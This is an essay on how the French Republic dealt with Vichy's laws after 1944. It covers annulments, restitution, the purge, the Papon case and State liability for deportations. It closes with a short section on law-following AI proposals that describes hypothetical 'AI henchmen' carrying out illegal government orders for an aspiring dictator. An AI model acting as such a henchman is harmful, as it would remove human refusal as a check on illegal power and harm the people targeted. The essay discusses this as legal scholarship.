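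Counting the laws still in force is harder still. Le Crom searched Légifrance, the state's legal database, in 2005 and found 68 Vichy laws still in force. Often only a few articles remained, most of them out of use. His examples include bans on touting for divorce business and on job and housing advertisements that ask for people without children. Lochak was still using his count of annulled and repealed texts in 2017. She also mentions a popular 2012 book by Cécile Desprairies, whose title refers to a hundred measures "still in force". That figure doesn't contradict Le Crom's 68, because a "measure" is a looser unit than a law and can include an institution that the Republic refounded under its own text.

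Lochak doubts that any tally can settle how much of Vichy lasted. One of her examples is a tax case that the Conseil d'État decided in July 2010, after research that the judicial officer advising the court called a heavy piece of "legal archaeology". A company was disputing how the authorities had valued its building. The method came from an administrative instruction of October 1941, which a Vichy law of March 1942 had given the force of statute. Nobody had put that law on the lists of 1944, so it stayed in force, and the government later copied the rules into the tax code. In 1975 a decree removed from the code the article that referred to them. The judges held that a decree could not repeal rules with the force of statute, so the 1941 method still governed the company's tax bill.

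The government repealed Vichy's compulsory identity card at once, but in 1955 the Republic introduced an optional one, without the thirteen-digit number or the word "Jew". Whether this counts as a break or as continuity depends on the period one considers and on whether one compares the titles of the laws or their contents.

### Why the government kept what it kept

The government had to attach a statement of reasons to each ordinance that validated a Vichy text. Many of these statements give no real reason. A common one was that the measure remained in line with the policy of "the present Government of the Republic", which Le Crom finds very odd wording for a law of Pétain's. Where the government did give reasons, he finds four, often mixed together.

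One reason for validating a text was that it was technical. The government validated Vichy's rules on the mating of bulls and rams, on health checks for silkworm eggs and on a bridge over the Seine at Tancarville, which seem to have little to do with the National Revolution, Pétain's programme of moral renewal. But it also validated for Alsace-Moselle a law of December 1942 on the family and the birth rate, and Le Crom does not accept that this law was unpolitical.

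Another reason for keeping some Vichy laws was stability. The government kept the rules of the special insurance schemes because the schemes could not have functioned without them. It also kept Vichy's August 1940 merger of France's three Red Cross societies, which was already in line with practice in other countries.

The government seldom justified keeping a text by arguing that it had improved people's lives, though it did so for miners' pensions. Yet that reason probably explains more of its decisions than any other. Georges Ripert, a leading jurist who had been a minister under Vichy, wrote in 1949 that where a text granted allowances, pensions or compensation, one could be certain that the government would annul it only in part or not at all. Ripert was hostile to the government and thought many of its other choices haphazard, but his claim fits the record. Under Vichy the number of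 people covered by social insurance had risen from 11.4 to 15.7 million in five years, by Lochak's figures. Annulling that expansion would have meant treating about four million people as if they had never been insured, which no government in 1945 would have done.

Le Crom finds that Vichy laws were most often kept because they continued earlier laws or had been in preparation before Vichy. Once parliament was out of the way, officials reused the old drafts. Parliament had considered more than twenty bills on pensions for old workers before Vichy created one in 1941, and Pétain is supposed to have boasted that he kept even other people's promises. The Chamber of Deputies passed a bill to protect tenant farmers in 1937, but the Senate blocked it. Vichy enacted a similar protection in September 1943, and the Provisional Government validated most of it in May 1945 and then strengthened it.

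An older draft was therefore weaker evidence of republican approval than the government suggested, since the Republic's own parliament had often refused to pass it. An older draft also did not always save a text from repeal. The compulsory identity card came from plans of the 1920s and 1930s, which governments had dropped partly because they feared the public's reaction. The card was as technical as the bridge, but the Provisional Government repealed it because Vichy had used it to mark out Jews. Yet the government kept the law of April 1941 that put the police of every town of more than 10,000 people under state control, although that reform had helped Vichy to hunt resisters, Jews and men avoiding forced labour. It seems to have treated the two differently because it needed a national police force and could do without the card.

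The government sometimes kept a Vichy institution while denying its origin. Vichy's Labour Charter, which the government annulled, had abolished the existing unions and set up "social committees" in larger firms. In December 1944 a member of the Consultative Assembly said that the bill on works councils was meant to absorb these "very imperfect" committees. Later writers on the subject called the idea that the councils descended from the committees unacceptable. Family policy carried over more openly. Georges Desmottes, who had drafted the law on family abandonment while working for Vichy's commissioner for the family, ran a minister's private office after the war. A Free French note had recommended the same pro-family policy but preferred the word "population", because "family" sounded patriarchal and reactionary.

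The government sorted Vichy's criminal laws in the same way as the rest, although the regime had been harshest there, according to Gibaud-Croset's *Le rétablissement de la légalité pénale républicaine à la Libération*. It removed the clauses that had kept Jews and Freemasons off juries, and took back police powers that Vichy had given to a wide range of officers. It moved more slowly on abortion. In 1941 Vichy had barred courts from suspending the sentences of people convicted of it. The government lifted the bar in June 1945 for women who had had abortions, but the health ministry objected to lifting it for the people who had performed them, and they had to wait until 1951.

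### Four statutes

**Forced labour.** In February 1943 Vichy began calling up whole age groups of young men to work in Germany. The provisional government voided the forced-labour acts in article 3 because, as Le Crom puts it, the enemy had dictated them. A man who had hidden in the hills to avoid the call-up had therefore broken no law. The government kept Vichy's laws on job placement and the labour inspectorate, which banned fee-charging agencies and gave the state wide control over hiring. It objected to sending men to work for Germany, but not to state direction of labour.

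Judges sometimes overlooked even this kind of nullity. Lochak records that after the Liberation some courts continued to convict people for breaking the statutes on Jews.

In April 1941 Vichy made 1 May a public holiday, the "festival of labour and social concord". On 28 April 1945, three days before the next one, the government declared the law void with the agreement of the unions, saying that it bore the stamp of Vichy's paternalism. Nobody objected to the day off, but the unions had marked 1 May long before Pétain and had good reason not to want it as his gift. On 30 April 1947 parliament made the day a holiday again, so that it now came from the Republic rather than from Pétain.

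**The duty to assist.** The duty to help a person in danger first entered French law as part of a Vichy measure to protect the German army. Vichy enacted it, together with a duty to report planned attacks, days after attacks on German officers and soldiers at Nantes and Bordeaux in October 1941. The criminal lawyer Henri Donnedieu de Vabres wrote in 1942 that events had prompted the law but that it also had a function of permanent value. The clause on assistance was easy to separate from the rest because the drafters had copied it from the pre-war draft code. In June 1945 the Provisional Government enacted its own version of the duty, which is still in the penal code. Under it, a passer-by who ignores a drowning child can go to prison.

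**Homosexual acts with minors.** French criminal law had not singled out homosexual acts since the Revolution. A Vichy law of 6 August 1942 made them an offence if one participant was under 21. The Provisional Government kept the offence when it amended article 331 of the penal code in February 1945. It said the Vichy reform was meant to prevent the corruption of minors and was beyond criticism in principle. The age of consent for heterosexual acts was 15.

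This decision counts against Le Crom's conclusion that the government annulled every text that attacked public liberties or discriminated between citizens, except for a few in the spirit of Vichy, "or simply the spirit of the time", that escaped. The 1942 law did discriminate, and it was not overlooked, since an official considered it and wrote a sentence in its defence. The four reasons for keeping texts don't quite cover this law either, because the government kept it out of agreement with it.

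Parliament repealed the provision on 4 August 1982. In August 2022, the Socialist senator Hussein Bourgi introduced a bill to compensate those convicted (Saulignac, 2025, *Proposition de loi (n° 1369), adoptée avec modifications par le Sénat*). The bill originally offered each person 10,000 euros, plus 150 euros for each day in custody (CNEWS, 2025, *Condamnations pour homosexualité*). The historian Régis Schlagdenhauffen estimates that courts convicted about 10,000 people under the age rule and about 40,000 for homosexual "public indecency", mostly men. The Republic, not Vichy, added the harsher penalty for that second offence, in 1960. Many of the convicted have died, so few people could claim.

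The two chambers disagree about the payments and the dates the bill covers. The senators removed the payments and made the bill start in 1945 instead of 1942, on the ground that the Republic should not apologise for Vichy's crimes. Their position follows from the doctrine of 1944, under which Vichy's acts were not France's. Hervé Saulignac, who steered the bill through the Assembly, answered that the Republic had taken on the law in 1945 and renewed it. That is plainly right about convictions after February 1945. For earlier convictions, his argument also requires that a state that approves a rule must answer for the sentences its courts have already passed under it. I think most people would accept this, since the judges were the same.

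The Assembly restored both the payments and the 1942 date on 18 December 2025. A joint committee of the two chambers met on 15 January 2026 (Sénat, 2026). The next day the bill went back to the Assembly's law committee (*Proposition de loi portant reconnaissance par la Nation et réparation des préjudices*, 2026), which suggests that the joint committee had failed to agree.

### Recovering stolen property

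Declaring the statutes on Jews void did not return a shop or a painting to its owner. Other people now held the property, and some had bought it in good faith. The government dealt with these holders in its *Ordonnance n° 45-770 du 21 avril 1945* (1945).

The case of Federico Gentili di Giuseppe, a Jewish collector of Italian origin, shows how the rules work. He died in Paris in April 1940, and his family fled the city soon after. A French judge appointed an administrator for the estate, and in 1941 the collection went to auction in Paris, where buyers working for Hermann Göring bought some of the pictures. After the war, five of the paintings came back from Germany and went to the Louvre.

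To recover the auctioned property, the heirs had to show that article 1 covered the sale. The article applies to disposals of property that resulted from sequestration, provisional administration, liquidation or any other measure outside the ordinary law in force in June 1940, whether Vichy or the Germans imposed it. Such disposals are automatically void, even if the owner physically helped with the sale. But ordinary law also allows a judge to appoint an administrator for an estate whose heirs are absent, so on paper this was a normal auction.

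The ordinance also covers sales that the owner agreed to. If Vichy's or the Germans' measures targeted the seller, the judge presumes duress unless the buyer proves that he paid a fair price, in which case the seller has to prove duress. This would not have helped the heirs, because they had not agreed to a sale and the article applies to land, businesses, copyrights and shares but does not mention paintings.

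The Paris court of appeal decided for the heirs on 2 June 1999. It found the sale void, despite the form of the auction, because persecution had kept the family away. The judges also had to lift the ordinance's time limit. Owners had six months from the legal end of hostilities, but a judge could excuse those who had been materially unable to act in time. The Louvre had to hand over the five paintings.

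When a judge finds a sale void, the owner takes the property back free of any mortgage that later holders have put on it. With narrow exceptions, the ordinance treats those holders as possessors in bad faith, so they must also give up the income they have drawn from the property. A later buyer who did not know the property's origin can sue the agents who hid it from him. The owner repays the purchase price only to the extent that he benefited from it, which mattered a great deal to people who had never received the money. A buyer who had paid more than a quarter below the fair price could also be fined the difference.

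The ordinance for undoing Vichy's thefts had gaps. Victims could not recover shares sold on the stock exchange in the usual way unless the buyer had known where they came from, and they could recover property requisitioned by the state only if a minister agreed that the public no longer needed it. The drafters also wanted to stop middlemen from charging victims a share of what they recovered. To punish this, they used the penalties in a Vichy law of 3 April 1942, which nobody had yet found void and which they described as "provisionally applicable".

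The five paintings were also a relatively easy case because the Louvre held them as works recovered from Germany and did not own them. Works that a museum has bought or accepted as gifts belong to public collections, which French law forbids the state to give away. Parliament therefore had to pass a special law to return one, as it did in February 2022 for fifteen works, including a Klimt landscape. The law of 22 July 2023 replaced this with a general procedure, under which the state or a town can release a work after a specialist commission examines the claim. It covers antisemitic persecution from 1933 onwards, so it also applies to losses in Germany and Austria that the 1945 ordinance, which started from June 1940, did not cover.

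### Madame Lamotte's farm

Claimants under the 1945 ordinance could use a procedure written for them, but someone harmed by a Vichy law that nobody had listed had to argue within that law. Madame Lamotte, who owned an estate called Le Sauberthier at Montluel, near Lyon, did so for most of a decade, as the Conseil d'État's *Minister of Agriculture c. Madame Lamotte* (1950) records. In August 1940 Vichy had allowed prefects to hand abandoned farmland to people who would cultivate it, and in January 1941 the prefect of the Ain granted her estate to a Monsieur de Testa for nine years. The Conseil annulled the grant in July 1942 because the land had not been uncultivated for two years, and in April 1943 it annulled a second order by the prefect. The prefect then issued a third order requisitioning the estate for the same man, which the Conseil also annulled.

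On 10 August 1944, the day the government in Algiers published its ordinance, the prefect granted de Testa the estate yet again, this time under a Vichy law of 23 May 1943. Article 4 of that law ruled out any administrative or judicial appeal against such a grant. The local administrative court at Lyon nevertheless annulled the grant in October 1946, and the minister of agriculture appealed.

On 17 February 1950, the Conseil d'État held that article 4 applied as long as nobody had found it void under the 1944 ordinance. The owner had therefore lost the right to go to the Lyon court, which should not have heard her case. But the Conseil also held that article 4 had not excluded the *recours pour excès de pouvoir*, the action by which anyone affected can ask it to annul an unlawful administrative act. This action is available against every administrative act, even if no text provides for it,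 because the general principles of law require respect for legality. The Conseil then annulled the grant because the prefect had made it only to defeat the Conseil's earlier judgments.

This reading was bold, because the statute was very clearly meant to rule out appeals. In *Darmon*, the Conseil could strike down Algeria's school quota on the ground that no statute had authorised it. Here a statute did exist, and the judges accepted that it was law but gave it almost no effect. This let them avoid deciding whether a court could declare a Vichy act void on its own authority, and it also protected citizens if a later parliament used the same words. Administrative lawyers remember the case for that protection. Long, Weil and colleagues, in *Ministre de l'Agriculture c/ Dame Lamotte*, file it under the scope of the action for excess of power.

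Le Crom, however, citing Ripert's 1949 book, says that a law of 9 August 1947 had annulled the law of 23 May 1943. If so, the Conseil was wrong in 1950 to treat the 1943 law as not yet annulled. The 1947 law may only have ended the 1943 law for the future, which Ripert or Le Crom then loosely called annulment. In that case the 1943 law would still have governed a grant made in 1944. Parliament may also have annulled only part of it, or the judges may have overlooked the 1947 law, although this seems unlikely in a case heard by their most senior formation. The wording of the 1947 law would settle the matter. Annulment would not have changed the result for Madame Lamotte, because without article 4 the Lyon court's judgment in her favour would have had a sound basis.

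## Judging those who obeyed and deciding who pays

In August 1944 the Provisional Government declared Vichy's texts void, but it still had to deal with the people who had applied them. A prefect who interned foreign Jews in 1942 had followed a law that the Republic now treated as never having existed. Courts had to decide whether his obedience excused him and who, if anyone, owed compensation to the people he had interned.

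### The trial of Pierre Pucheu

The Algiers Committee tried one of Vichy's ministers before it had written any rules on obedience. Pierre Pucheu, a business executive, was interior minister from the summer of 1941 to April 1942. While he held the post, Vichy set up the special sections and the Germans shot the hostages from Châteaubriant. After the Allied landings in North Africa, he left for Spain and asked Giraud to let him fight. Giraud agreed, on condition that he came discreetly. Pucheu reached Morocco in May 1943, where the French authorities put him under house arrest and then in prison. In September the Committee resolved to bring Pétain and the members of his "pseudo-governments" to justice.

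A military tribunal in Algiers tried Pucheu from 4 to 11 March 1944. Prosecutors charged him with treason under articles of the penal code that predated Vichy, so they did not need to create a new offence. He could answer that he had served a government empowered by parliament and recognised by the United States. The judges could hardly accept this without denying the authority of the Committee that had set up their court. Most of the files were in occupied France, and the prosecution could not prove the most serious accusation, that he had chosen which prisoners the Germans would shoot.

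The tribunal sentenced Pucheu to death. De Gaulle refused a pardon, later citing reason of state, and a firing squad shot Pucheu on 20 March. The trial established that a minister could not defend himself by arguing that Vichy was the lawful government, but it did not help courts judge the clerks and policemen below him, who had made no policy.

### When obedience was a defence

Officials still in their posts in the summer of 1944 faced threats from both sides. On 15 June Vichy issued a law, listed in EHRI's *texte de la loi du 15 juin 1944 réprimant les actes*, under which officials could be imprisoned for acting against its laws or orders. Twelve days later the Provisional Government in Algiers issued its ordinance on purging the administration, under which officials could lose their careers for obeying Vichy too eagerly.

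The ordinary criminal law gave little protection to those who had obeyed Vichy. Under the penal code of 1810, killing or wounding was no crime if the law required it and a legitimate authority had ordered it. Once Vichy's laws were void and its authority illegitimate, neither condition held. If the courts had applied the same logic to every arrest made under Vichy's laws, they could have convicted thousands of policemen.

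Under the 1944 ordinances on collaboration, a person therefore committed no offence if he had strictly carried out the orders he received, without personal initiative and without going beyond them. The same applied to someone who had simply done his job and had not willingly taken part in an act against the nation. The purge ordinance of 27 June allowed sanctions, up to dismissal without a pension, against officials who had helped the enemy, hindered the war effort, attacked public liberties or sought to profit from Vichy's rules, but it contained a similar exception.

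This excuse could apply to an order from an illegitimate government, because it concerned the official's blame and not the order's validity. Didkowski, the prefect who had pressed a tram company to dismiss staff, had clearly acted on his own initiative, and so, arguably, had the schools inspector Pironon. But a Paris policeman who in July 1942 only went to the addresses on his cards and arrested whoever he found had a good claim to be excused, even though the round-up depended on thousands of men doing the same.

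The government excused officials who had strictly carried out orders because it needed a police force and because junior officials had been less able to refuse than prefects. The rule also benefited officials who had never asked whether their orders were lawful, since strict execution did not require them to ask.

The government treated senior figures differently. An ordinance of 26 August 1944 created the offence of national indignity, which a person could commit simply by having held certain posts, including office in Vichy's government and senior positions in the General Commission for Jewish Questions. Joining a collaborationist organisation or spreading its propaganda also counted. Those convicted lost their civic rights and access to public employment. A former director could not escape this penalty by proving that he had only followed his minister's orders.

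The offence was new and applied to past conduct, although the Provisional Government had just condemned the exceptional courts that Vichy had used to punish people retroactively. Defenders of the measure replied that taking away a citizen's rights was different from punishing a crime. That distinction is weak, because people lost their jobs and their votes for conduct that was not an offence at the time, though these penalties were much less severe than execution.

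### The purge in practice

Historians estimate that resisters and crowds killed about nine thousand suspected collaborators without a proper trial, many of them before the Liberation. In Lyon, Yves Farge, the Commissioner of the Republic, set up courts martial to slow the killing in the streets. Gibaud-Croset notes that the courts tried to let the accused defend themselves, but she does not regard their sentences as criminal penalties, because no statute had created them. De Gaulle took the same view and insisted that only magistrates appointed by the State could dispense justice.

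The official courts, which parliament wound up in 1949, passed about 6,800 death sentences, more than half of them in absentia. The government carried out fewer than 800. Nearly 50,000 people lost their civic rights as their main penalty. About 11,000 civil servants were punished, according to an official count, but historians who include public enterprises such as the railways put the number at more than 20,000.

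These figures reflect little of the persecution of Jews. Lochak (2012), in *Le droit, la mémoire, l'histoire*, writes that the trials hardly took Vichy's anti-Jewish policy into account, because the legal texts covered only treason and collaboration and few people at the time asked for anything else. René Bousquet, who had agreed to deliver foreign Jews to the Germans, came before the High Court in 1949. The judges convicted him only of national indignity and lifted the penalty at once because he had also helped the Resistance.

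Civil servants were often judged by colleagues who had also stayed in their posts. The gendarmerie, France's military police, had two types of commission. According to *L'épuration administrative* (2023), one had five officers, the other had three non-commissioned officers and two officers, and both sent their files up the chain of command. The members knew what an order to a gendarme had meant in 1943, so they could judge well how much freedom he had had, but they also had reason to be lenient about conduct like their own.

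The Conseil d'État, which had applied Vichy's statutes during the war, now protected some of the officials accused of applying them. In *CE, Assemblée, 26 octobre 1945, Sieur Aramu* (1945), it ruled that nobody could lawfully receive a purge sanction without first having a real chance to present a defence. It based this partly on general principles of law that applied even without a written text, as it had in 1944 for the woman with the newspaper kiosk.

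The government could get round this protection by retiring officials. An official named Botton persuaded the Conseil d'État in November 1945 to annul the orders by which the Commissioner of the Republic in Bordeaux had suspended him, but the government had already retired him under an ordinance of 7 January 1944. The ordinance allowed it to pension off anyone with fifteen years' service, without giving a reason, until a year after the end of hostilities.

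Botton challenged his retirement and lost in 1946. The judges said they could not review the ordinance because the Algiers Committee had issued it using legislative power. They added that the ordinance specified no grounds for retirement, so it was not for them to decide whether he was still fit to work. The power was milder than the one Vichy had given itself in July 1940, because Botton kept a pension. But the Conseil again refused to question legislation made without a parliament, this time by de Gaulle's side.

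### Papon and manifestly illegal orders

Maurice Papon's career did not suffer in the purge. As secretary general of the Gironde prefecture from 1942, he had supervised its office for Jewish questions. At the Liberation he became chief of staff to the Commissioner of the Republic in Bordeaux, whose orders against Botton the Conseil later annulled. He went on to head the Paris police and then serve as a minister, until 1981, when the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* published documents about his wartime role.

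Prosecutors could still charge him because a law of 26 December 1964, passed unanimously by deputies and senators, had removed the time limit on prosecuting crimes against humanity. After long procedural battles and the trials of the Gestapo officer Klaus Barbie and the Milice member Paul Touvier, Papon went on trial in Bordeaux in October 1997. In April 1998 the jury convicted him of complicity in crimes against humanity for arrests and detentions linked to four convoys but acquitted him of complicity in murder. The court sentenced him to ten years in prison. He also had to pay the civil parties more than 700,000 euros in damages, according to the International Crimes Database's *Papon v. France*.

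By then the rule on obedience had changed. Under the penal code that took effect in 1994, an order from a legitimate authority excuses an act unless the act is manifestly illegal. For crimes against humanity, neither a statute nor an order excuses anyone, though a court may take either into account when setting the sentence. In January 1997 the Cour de cassation, France's highest ordinary court, allowed Papon's trial to go ahead and ruled that an order to commit crimes against humanity is always manifestly illegal.

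The two rules can lead to opposite results. In 1944 a judge asked what the official had added to his orders, whereas in 1997 the judge asked what the official had been ordered to do. A policeman who only arrested the people named on his cards in July 1942 has a defence under the 1944 rule. He has none under the 1997 rule if he knew enough about the purpose of the arrests to count as an accomplice. The 1997 rule also doesn't require the policeman to work out whether Pétain had lawfully become head of state, since the order would be just as criminal coming from a lawful government.

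One objection is that the illegality was not manifest to everyone at the time, since law reviews discussed the statutes on Jews as ordinary legislation and the Conseil d'État applied them. The objection is weaker in Papon's case, which concerned convoys, because an instruction to put children on a train to a transit camp was more plainly criminal than a statute that barred a man from teaching. It is stronger for the clerk who compiled the card index in October 1940, two years before the deportations from Bordeaux.

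Papon's case was also easier than the policeman's, because he would have failed the test of 1944 too. Sophie Boissard, the judicial officer who advised the Conseil d'État in Papon's later claim against the State, described how he had gone beyond his duty. In passages that Lochak quotes, she said he had put all his skill into making the operations run smoothly and had "scrupulously" told the Germans about each escape. She concluded that he had behaved as a pure technician who refused to think about the consequences.

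Papon fled to Switzerland in October 1999, just before the Cour de cassation was due to hear his appeal. The court dismissed the appeal because he had not surrendered to custody. In July 2002 the European Court of Human Rights held that this dismissal had denied him a fair hearing. The Cour de cassation reopened the appeal and rejected it on its merits on 11 June 2004, so his conviction stood.

### Void acts and unpaid victims

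Nullity worked well for people who had lost a shop or a post, since the law could treat the loss as never having happened. But declaring an internment order void did not give anyone back the months spent in the camp. The only remedy was money, so someone had to be held liable for paying it.

Ganascia, a judge in Algeria who had lost his post under the statute on Jews, asked for compensation for the harm his dismissal had caused. The Conseil d'État, over which Cassin presided, refused in June 1946. According to Lochak, it held that people in Ganascia's position could claim only the pay they had missed, unless a special law provided for more. An adviser in a later case explained that the dismissals came from a de facto authority and had been annulled retroactively, so nobody could attribute their effects to the French State. Raymond Odent, who advised the court in Ganascia's case, called this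 a legal fiction in his lectures.

In 1952 the court confirmed the refusal in two cases, Époux Giraud in January and Remise in July. Lenica (2009), in *La responsabilité de l'État du fait de la déportation de personnes victimes*, explains that the judges came to treat harm done under Vichy's laws like war damage. In French law, the State owes nothing for war damage unless parliament makes an exception. Parliament had made one in May 1946 by extending war victims' pensions to people deported on political or racial grounds, but only if they were French nationals. The courts then treated the pension as a reason to refuse any further claim. Many of the deported were foreigners, and for decades neither they nor their families could claim the pension or damages.

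This was a strange use of nullity, because a French court normally treats an unlawful administrative act as a fault for which the victim can claim compensation. Here, the more completely the Republic condemned an act, the less it owed the person it had harmed. This reasoning also assumed that the officials who carried out the act had not been acting for the State, yet the government validated their other administrative acts and kept most of these officials on the payroll.

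The courts refused compensation on the ground that Vichy had not been the French State. A better argument for leaving compensation to parliament was that France in 1946 was nearly bankrupt and had millions of war victims, and legislators could share out limited money more evenly than judges deciding one lawsuit at a time. That would have justified limiting the payments.

### Whether Vichy was France

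Presidents defended that idea for half a century, beginning with de Gaulle, and Lochak writes that lawyers came to describe the regime as a parenthesis. When campaigners asked François Mitterrand to acknowledge France's part in the deportations, he took the same position, replying on 14 July 1992 that the Republic was not accountable. The following February his government created a national day of commemoration by a decree that attributed the persecutions to the "de facto authority".

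In a television interview in September 1994 about his own time as a Vichy official, Mitterrand again refused to apologise in France's name, saying that "the Republic has nothing to do with that". De Gaulle, who had no Vichy past to protect, had held the same view, though Mitterrand's past made it easy to dismiss his refusal as self-protection.

The objections to a president saying that France delivered the Jews deserve serious consideration. The statement may seem to concede that Pétain legitimately represented France, which de Gaulle's lawyers spent four years denying. The president also speaks for a country that included people who hid Jews, soldiers who fought alongside de Gaulle, and the victims themselves.

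Jacques Chirac broke with this position on 16 July 1995, at the ceremony for the victims of the Vélodrome d'Hiver round-up. He said that French people and the French State had assisted the occupier's criminal madness, and that "France, that day, accomplished the irreparable". He spoke of a collective fault and of a debt to the deported that would never lapse. François Hollande in 2012 and Emmanuel Macron in 2017 repeated that France was responsible. Marine Le Pen, then a presidential candidate, denied it in April 2017, so the older view survives in politics.

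Chirac was describing a moral debt, but lawyers quickly used his words. Stéphane Austry, who advised the Conseil d'État in the Pelletier case of 2001, asked why democratic France should not answer for Vichy's complicity when democratic Germany answered for the Third Reich. A Gaullist can reply that Germany, unlike France, had no rival government that its enemies recognised and that then took power. But that reply concerns who lawfully governed France, while victims were claiming against the State, which has the same legal personality, treasury and civil service whoever governs it.

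The argument from continuity therefore does not require accepting that Pétain held power lawfully. A State can be answerable for what its police did under an unlawful government, much as a company must answer for its staff even when an impostor is running it. The argument also explains how the Conseil could hold the State liable for Vichy's conduct and yet, in the 2018 dispute over de Gaulle's papers, recognise only the institutions in exile as legal.

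### How the courts changed their minds

The Pelletier decision of 6 April 2001 was a cautious first step. In July 2000 the government had decreed payments to the orphans of Jews deported from France, and other claimants objected that it was favouring one group of victims. The Conseil upheld the decree, reasoning that children whose parents had been deported in the antisemitic persecutions were in a different situation. It added that the decree did not change the conditions for suing the State. Austry had urged the judges to abandon the rule of 1946, but Lenica points out that, after this remark, a lawyer could still think the decisions of 1952 stood.

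The judges abandoned the old rule a year later, in a claim that Papon himself brought. French law requires a public employer to cover damages that a court awards against an official for his work, unless he committed a personal fault separable from his duties. *La garantie fonctionnelle au bénéfice de Maurice Papon* (2008) traces this duty to a general principle that the Conseil recognised in 1963. Papon asked the State to pay the whole sum he owed, so the judges had to decide whether he alone had been at fault or the State had been as well.

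Boissard (2002) started from the distinction French courts have drawn since 1873 between a personal fault and a fault of the service. She had to show that the deportations were a fault of the service even though they had followed laws that looked regular at the time. She relied on the 1944 ordinance, which had declared the discriminatory acts void from the beginning, so the officials who applied them had acted without any legal basis. Acting illegally is a fault, so the State that employed them was at fault.

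The Conseil d'État (2002) agreed on 12 April. It accepted the criminal court's findings of fact but judged for itself whether Papon's fault was personal. It found that German pressure alone could not explain his conduct, which was inexcusable. It then listed what the French administration had done without direct compulsion from the occupier, and independently of Papon:

- opened the internment camp at Mérignac, near Bordeaux
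- allowed the prefect, from October 1940, to intern foreign Jews there
- set up an office at the prefecture that kept a file of Jews
- ordered the police to help with arrests, and officials to help with the convoys to Drancy

The judges divided the damages equally between Papon and the State. Boissard had proposed that the State pay 200,000 euros out of a total of 720,000. She thought the administration bore far more responsibility than Papon for the deportations from the region as a whole, but that he had played the larger part in the arrests for which the jury convicted him. The court did not explain the equal split. Lochak remarks that it was much more favourable to Papon than Boissard's proposal, and probably to the victims as well, since nobody could be sure that he would pay.

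In the same decision the Conseil held that the ordinance of 1944 could not have made the State immune. It reasoned that voiding the statutes on Jews for their "manifest illegality" necessarily implied that applying them could be a fault. It is doubtful that the ordinance's drafters meant this, since Cassin, who had worked on it, presided over the court that refused Ganascia's claim less than two years later. But the inference from the text is sound, because calling an act illegal ordinarily does imply fault. The Conseil had itself applied these statutes as law in 1942, and some commentators saw its change of position as repentance for that.

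The judges' two advisers also disagreed about the effect of nullity. Boissard relied on nullity reaching back to 1940. Lenica, who advised the court seven years later, argued that the Papon decision had neutralised that retroactive effect. If the acts had never existed, he reasoned, the arrests would have had no connection with any public power, and under French rules the ordinary courts would have had to award the damages. To keep the cases, the administrative courts had to treat Vichy's acts as illegal but real enough to be attributed to the State. Both advisers reached the same result, but only by giving up part of the fiction of 1944.

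In June 2002 the Paris administrative court heard a claim by a federation of former deportees and resisters for one symbolic franc. The minister argued that the Republic could not be confused with the regime that had negated it. The court replied that the State continues through changes of regime and must accept everything it inherits from earlier ones.

In the Lipietz case, the administrative court in Toulouse ordered the State and the national railway, the SNCF, in 2006 to pay 15,000 euros for each victim. French authorities had arrested members of the family in May 1944 and sent them to Drancy in a cattle wagon. The journey took about thirty hours, and they received water once. They stayed at Drancy in fear of deportation until 17 August. The SNCF appealed, and in 2007 the Conseil d'État ruled that administrative courts had no power to judge a private-law company that had not been exercising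 public authority.

### The opinion of 2009

By 2009 more than twenty administrative courts had over 400 similar cases pending. Madeleine Hoffman-Glemane brought one of them. French police had arrested her father, Joseph Kaplon, a Polish-born leather worker, on 14 May 1941 as he walked across the Faubourg Saint-Antoine in Paris. He was deported to Auschwitz on the first convoy from France, on 27 March 1942, and did not return. She asked for 200,000 euros for his suffering and 80,000 for herself.

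The defence and interior ministers answered that she had sued too late, since claims on the State normally lapse after four years. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy objected that the State could not honour its debt in speeches and then use a procedural device to avoid it in court. The Paris court also saw a difficulty, because the courts had held from 1946 until 2002 that victims had no claim, and victims could hardly be blamed for not bringing one. It asked the Conseil d'État for an opinion.

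In its opinion of 16 February, the Conseil d'État (2009) defined the State's responsibility more broadly than before. It held the State responsible for all damage caused by acts that the occupier had not directly compelled and that had allowed or helped the deportation of Jews from France, such as arrests, internments and transfers to transit camps. The judges noted that 76,000 people had been deported, including 11,000 children, and that fewer than 3,000 had returned.

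The Conseil then held that the State had already compensated the victims as far as it could. It counted the pensions, which parliament had gradually opened to foreigners, the payments to orphans, the commission that compensated stolen property and the money given to the Foundation for the Memory of the Shoah. It also held that money could not replace solemn recognition, and it treated Chirac's speech as part of that recognition. Because this made the question of time limits pointless, the Conseil did not answer it.

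According to inquiries made for the case, the French payments compared well with those of other European countries, all of which had used flat rates. Lenica also argued that full compensation would force each family to prove its own suffering with documents. He admitted that fifteen years earlier he would have advised the opposite, because the schemes still had large gaps and no president had yet acknowledged the State's fault.

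His answer was weakest on people whom every scheme had missed. He suggested as a fallback that the judges might leave them a right to sue for a flat sum, but he preferred to allow no such claims because he thought the Foundation's work completed the reparation. The Foundation supports organisations that help survivors, though this gives an overlooked survivor no claim. The Conseil did not adopt the fallback. Lochak judges that the practical result closely resembles the old immunity, although the reasoning is the opposite. The administrative courts that had similar cases followed the opinion and dismissed them.

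## What designers of law-following AI say about disputed governments

In 1998 a jury convicted Papon for his part in arrests that he could have refused to help organise in 1942. Some lawyers now want AI systems that would refuse illegal orders as soon as they receive them. The fullest proposal is *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and two other legal scholars, which the Fordham Law Review published in 2025. O'Keefe directs research at the Institute for Law & AI. *Law-Following AI* is about future "AI agents", meaning systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, and do it as well as a human expert.

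### What the agent refuses

A law-following agent works loyally for its principal, the person who gives it instructions, but refuses to break the law for him. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal more than it helped him. They compare the henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit.

Designers of law-following AI worry most about AI henchmen in government, meaning AI agents that would carry out illegal orders. An aspiring dictator needs soldiers, policemen and clerks to cooperate, and some may refuse. Replacing them with AI henchmen would remove that obstacle. The obstacle was weaker in occupied France than this suggests, since most officials cooperated, but a few policemen in Nancy saved hundreds of people.

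The principle is old. Under the law of agency, a human agent has to obey instructions only if they are lawful, and is still personally liable for unlawful acts. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI systems a similar duty but no rights, and would have governments test AI agents for compliance before using them in sensitive work.

Designers of law-following AI have not settled which laws should bind an AI agent. Their candidates are the central parts of constitutional and criminal law and the basic rules on civil wrongs. They don't want the agent to obey every law, since laws against murder matter more than laws against jaywalking. They would also let it take some legal risk, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

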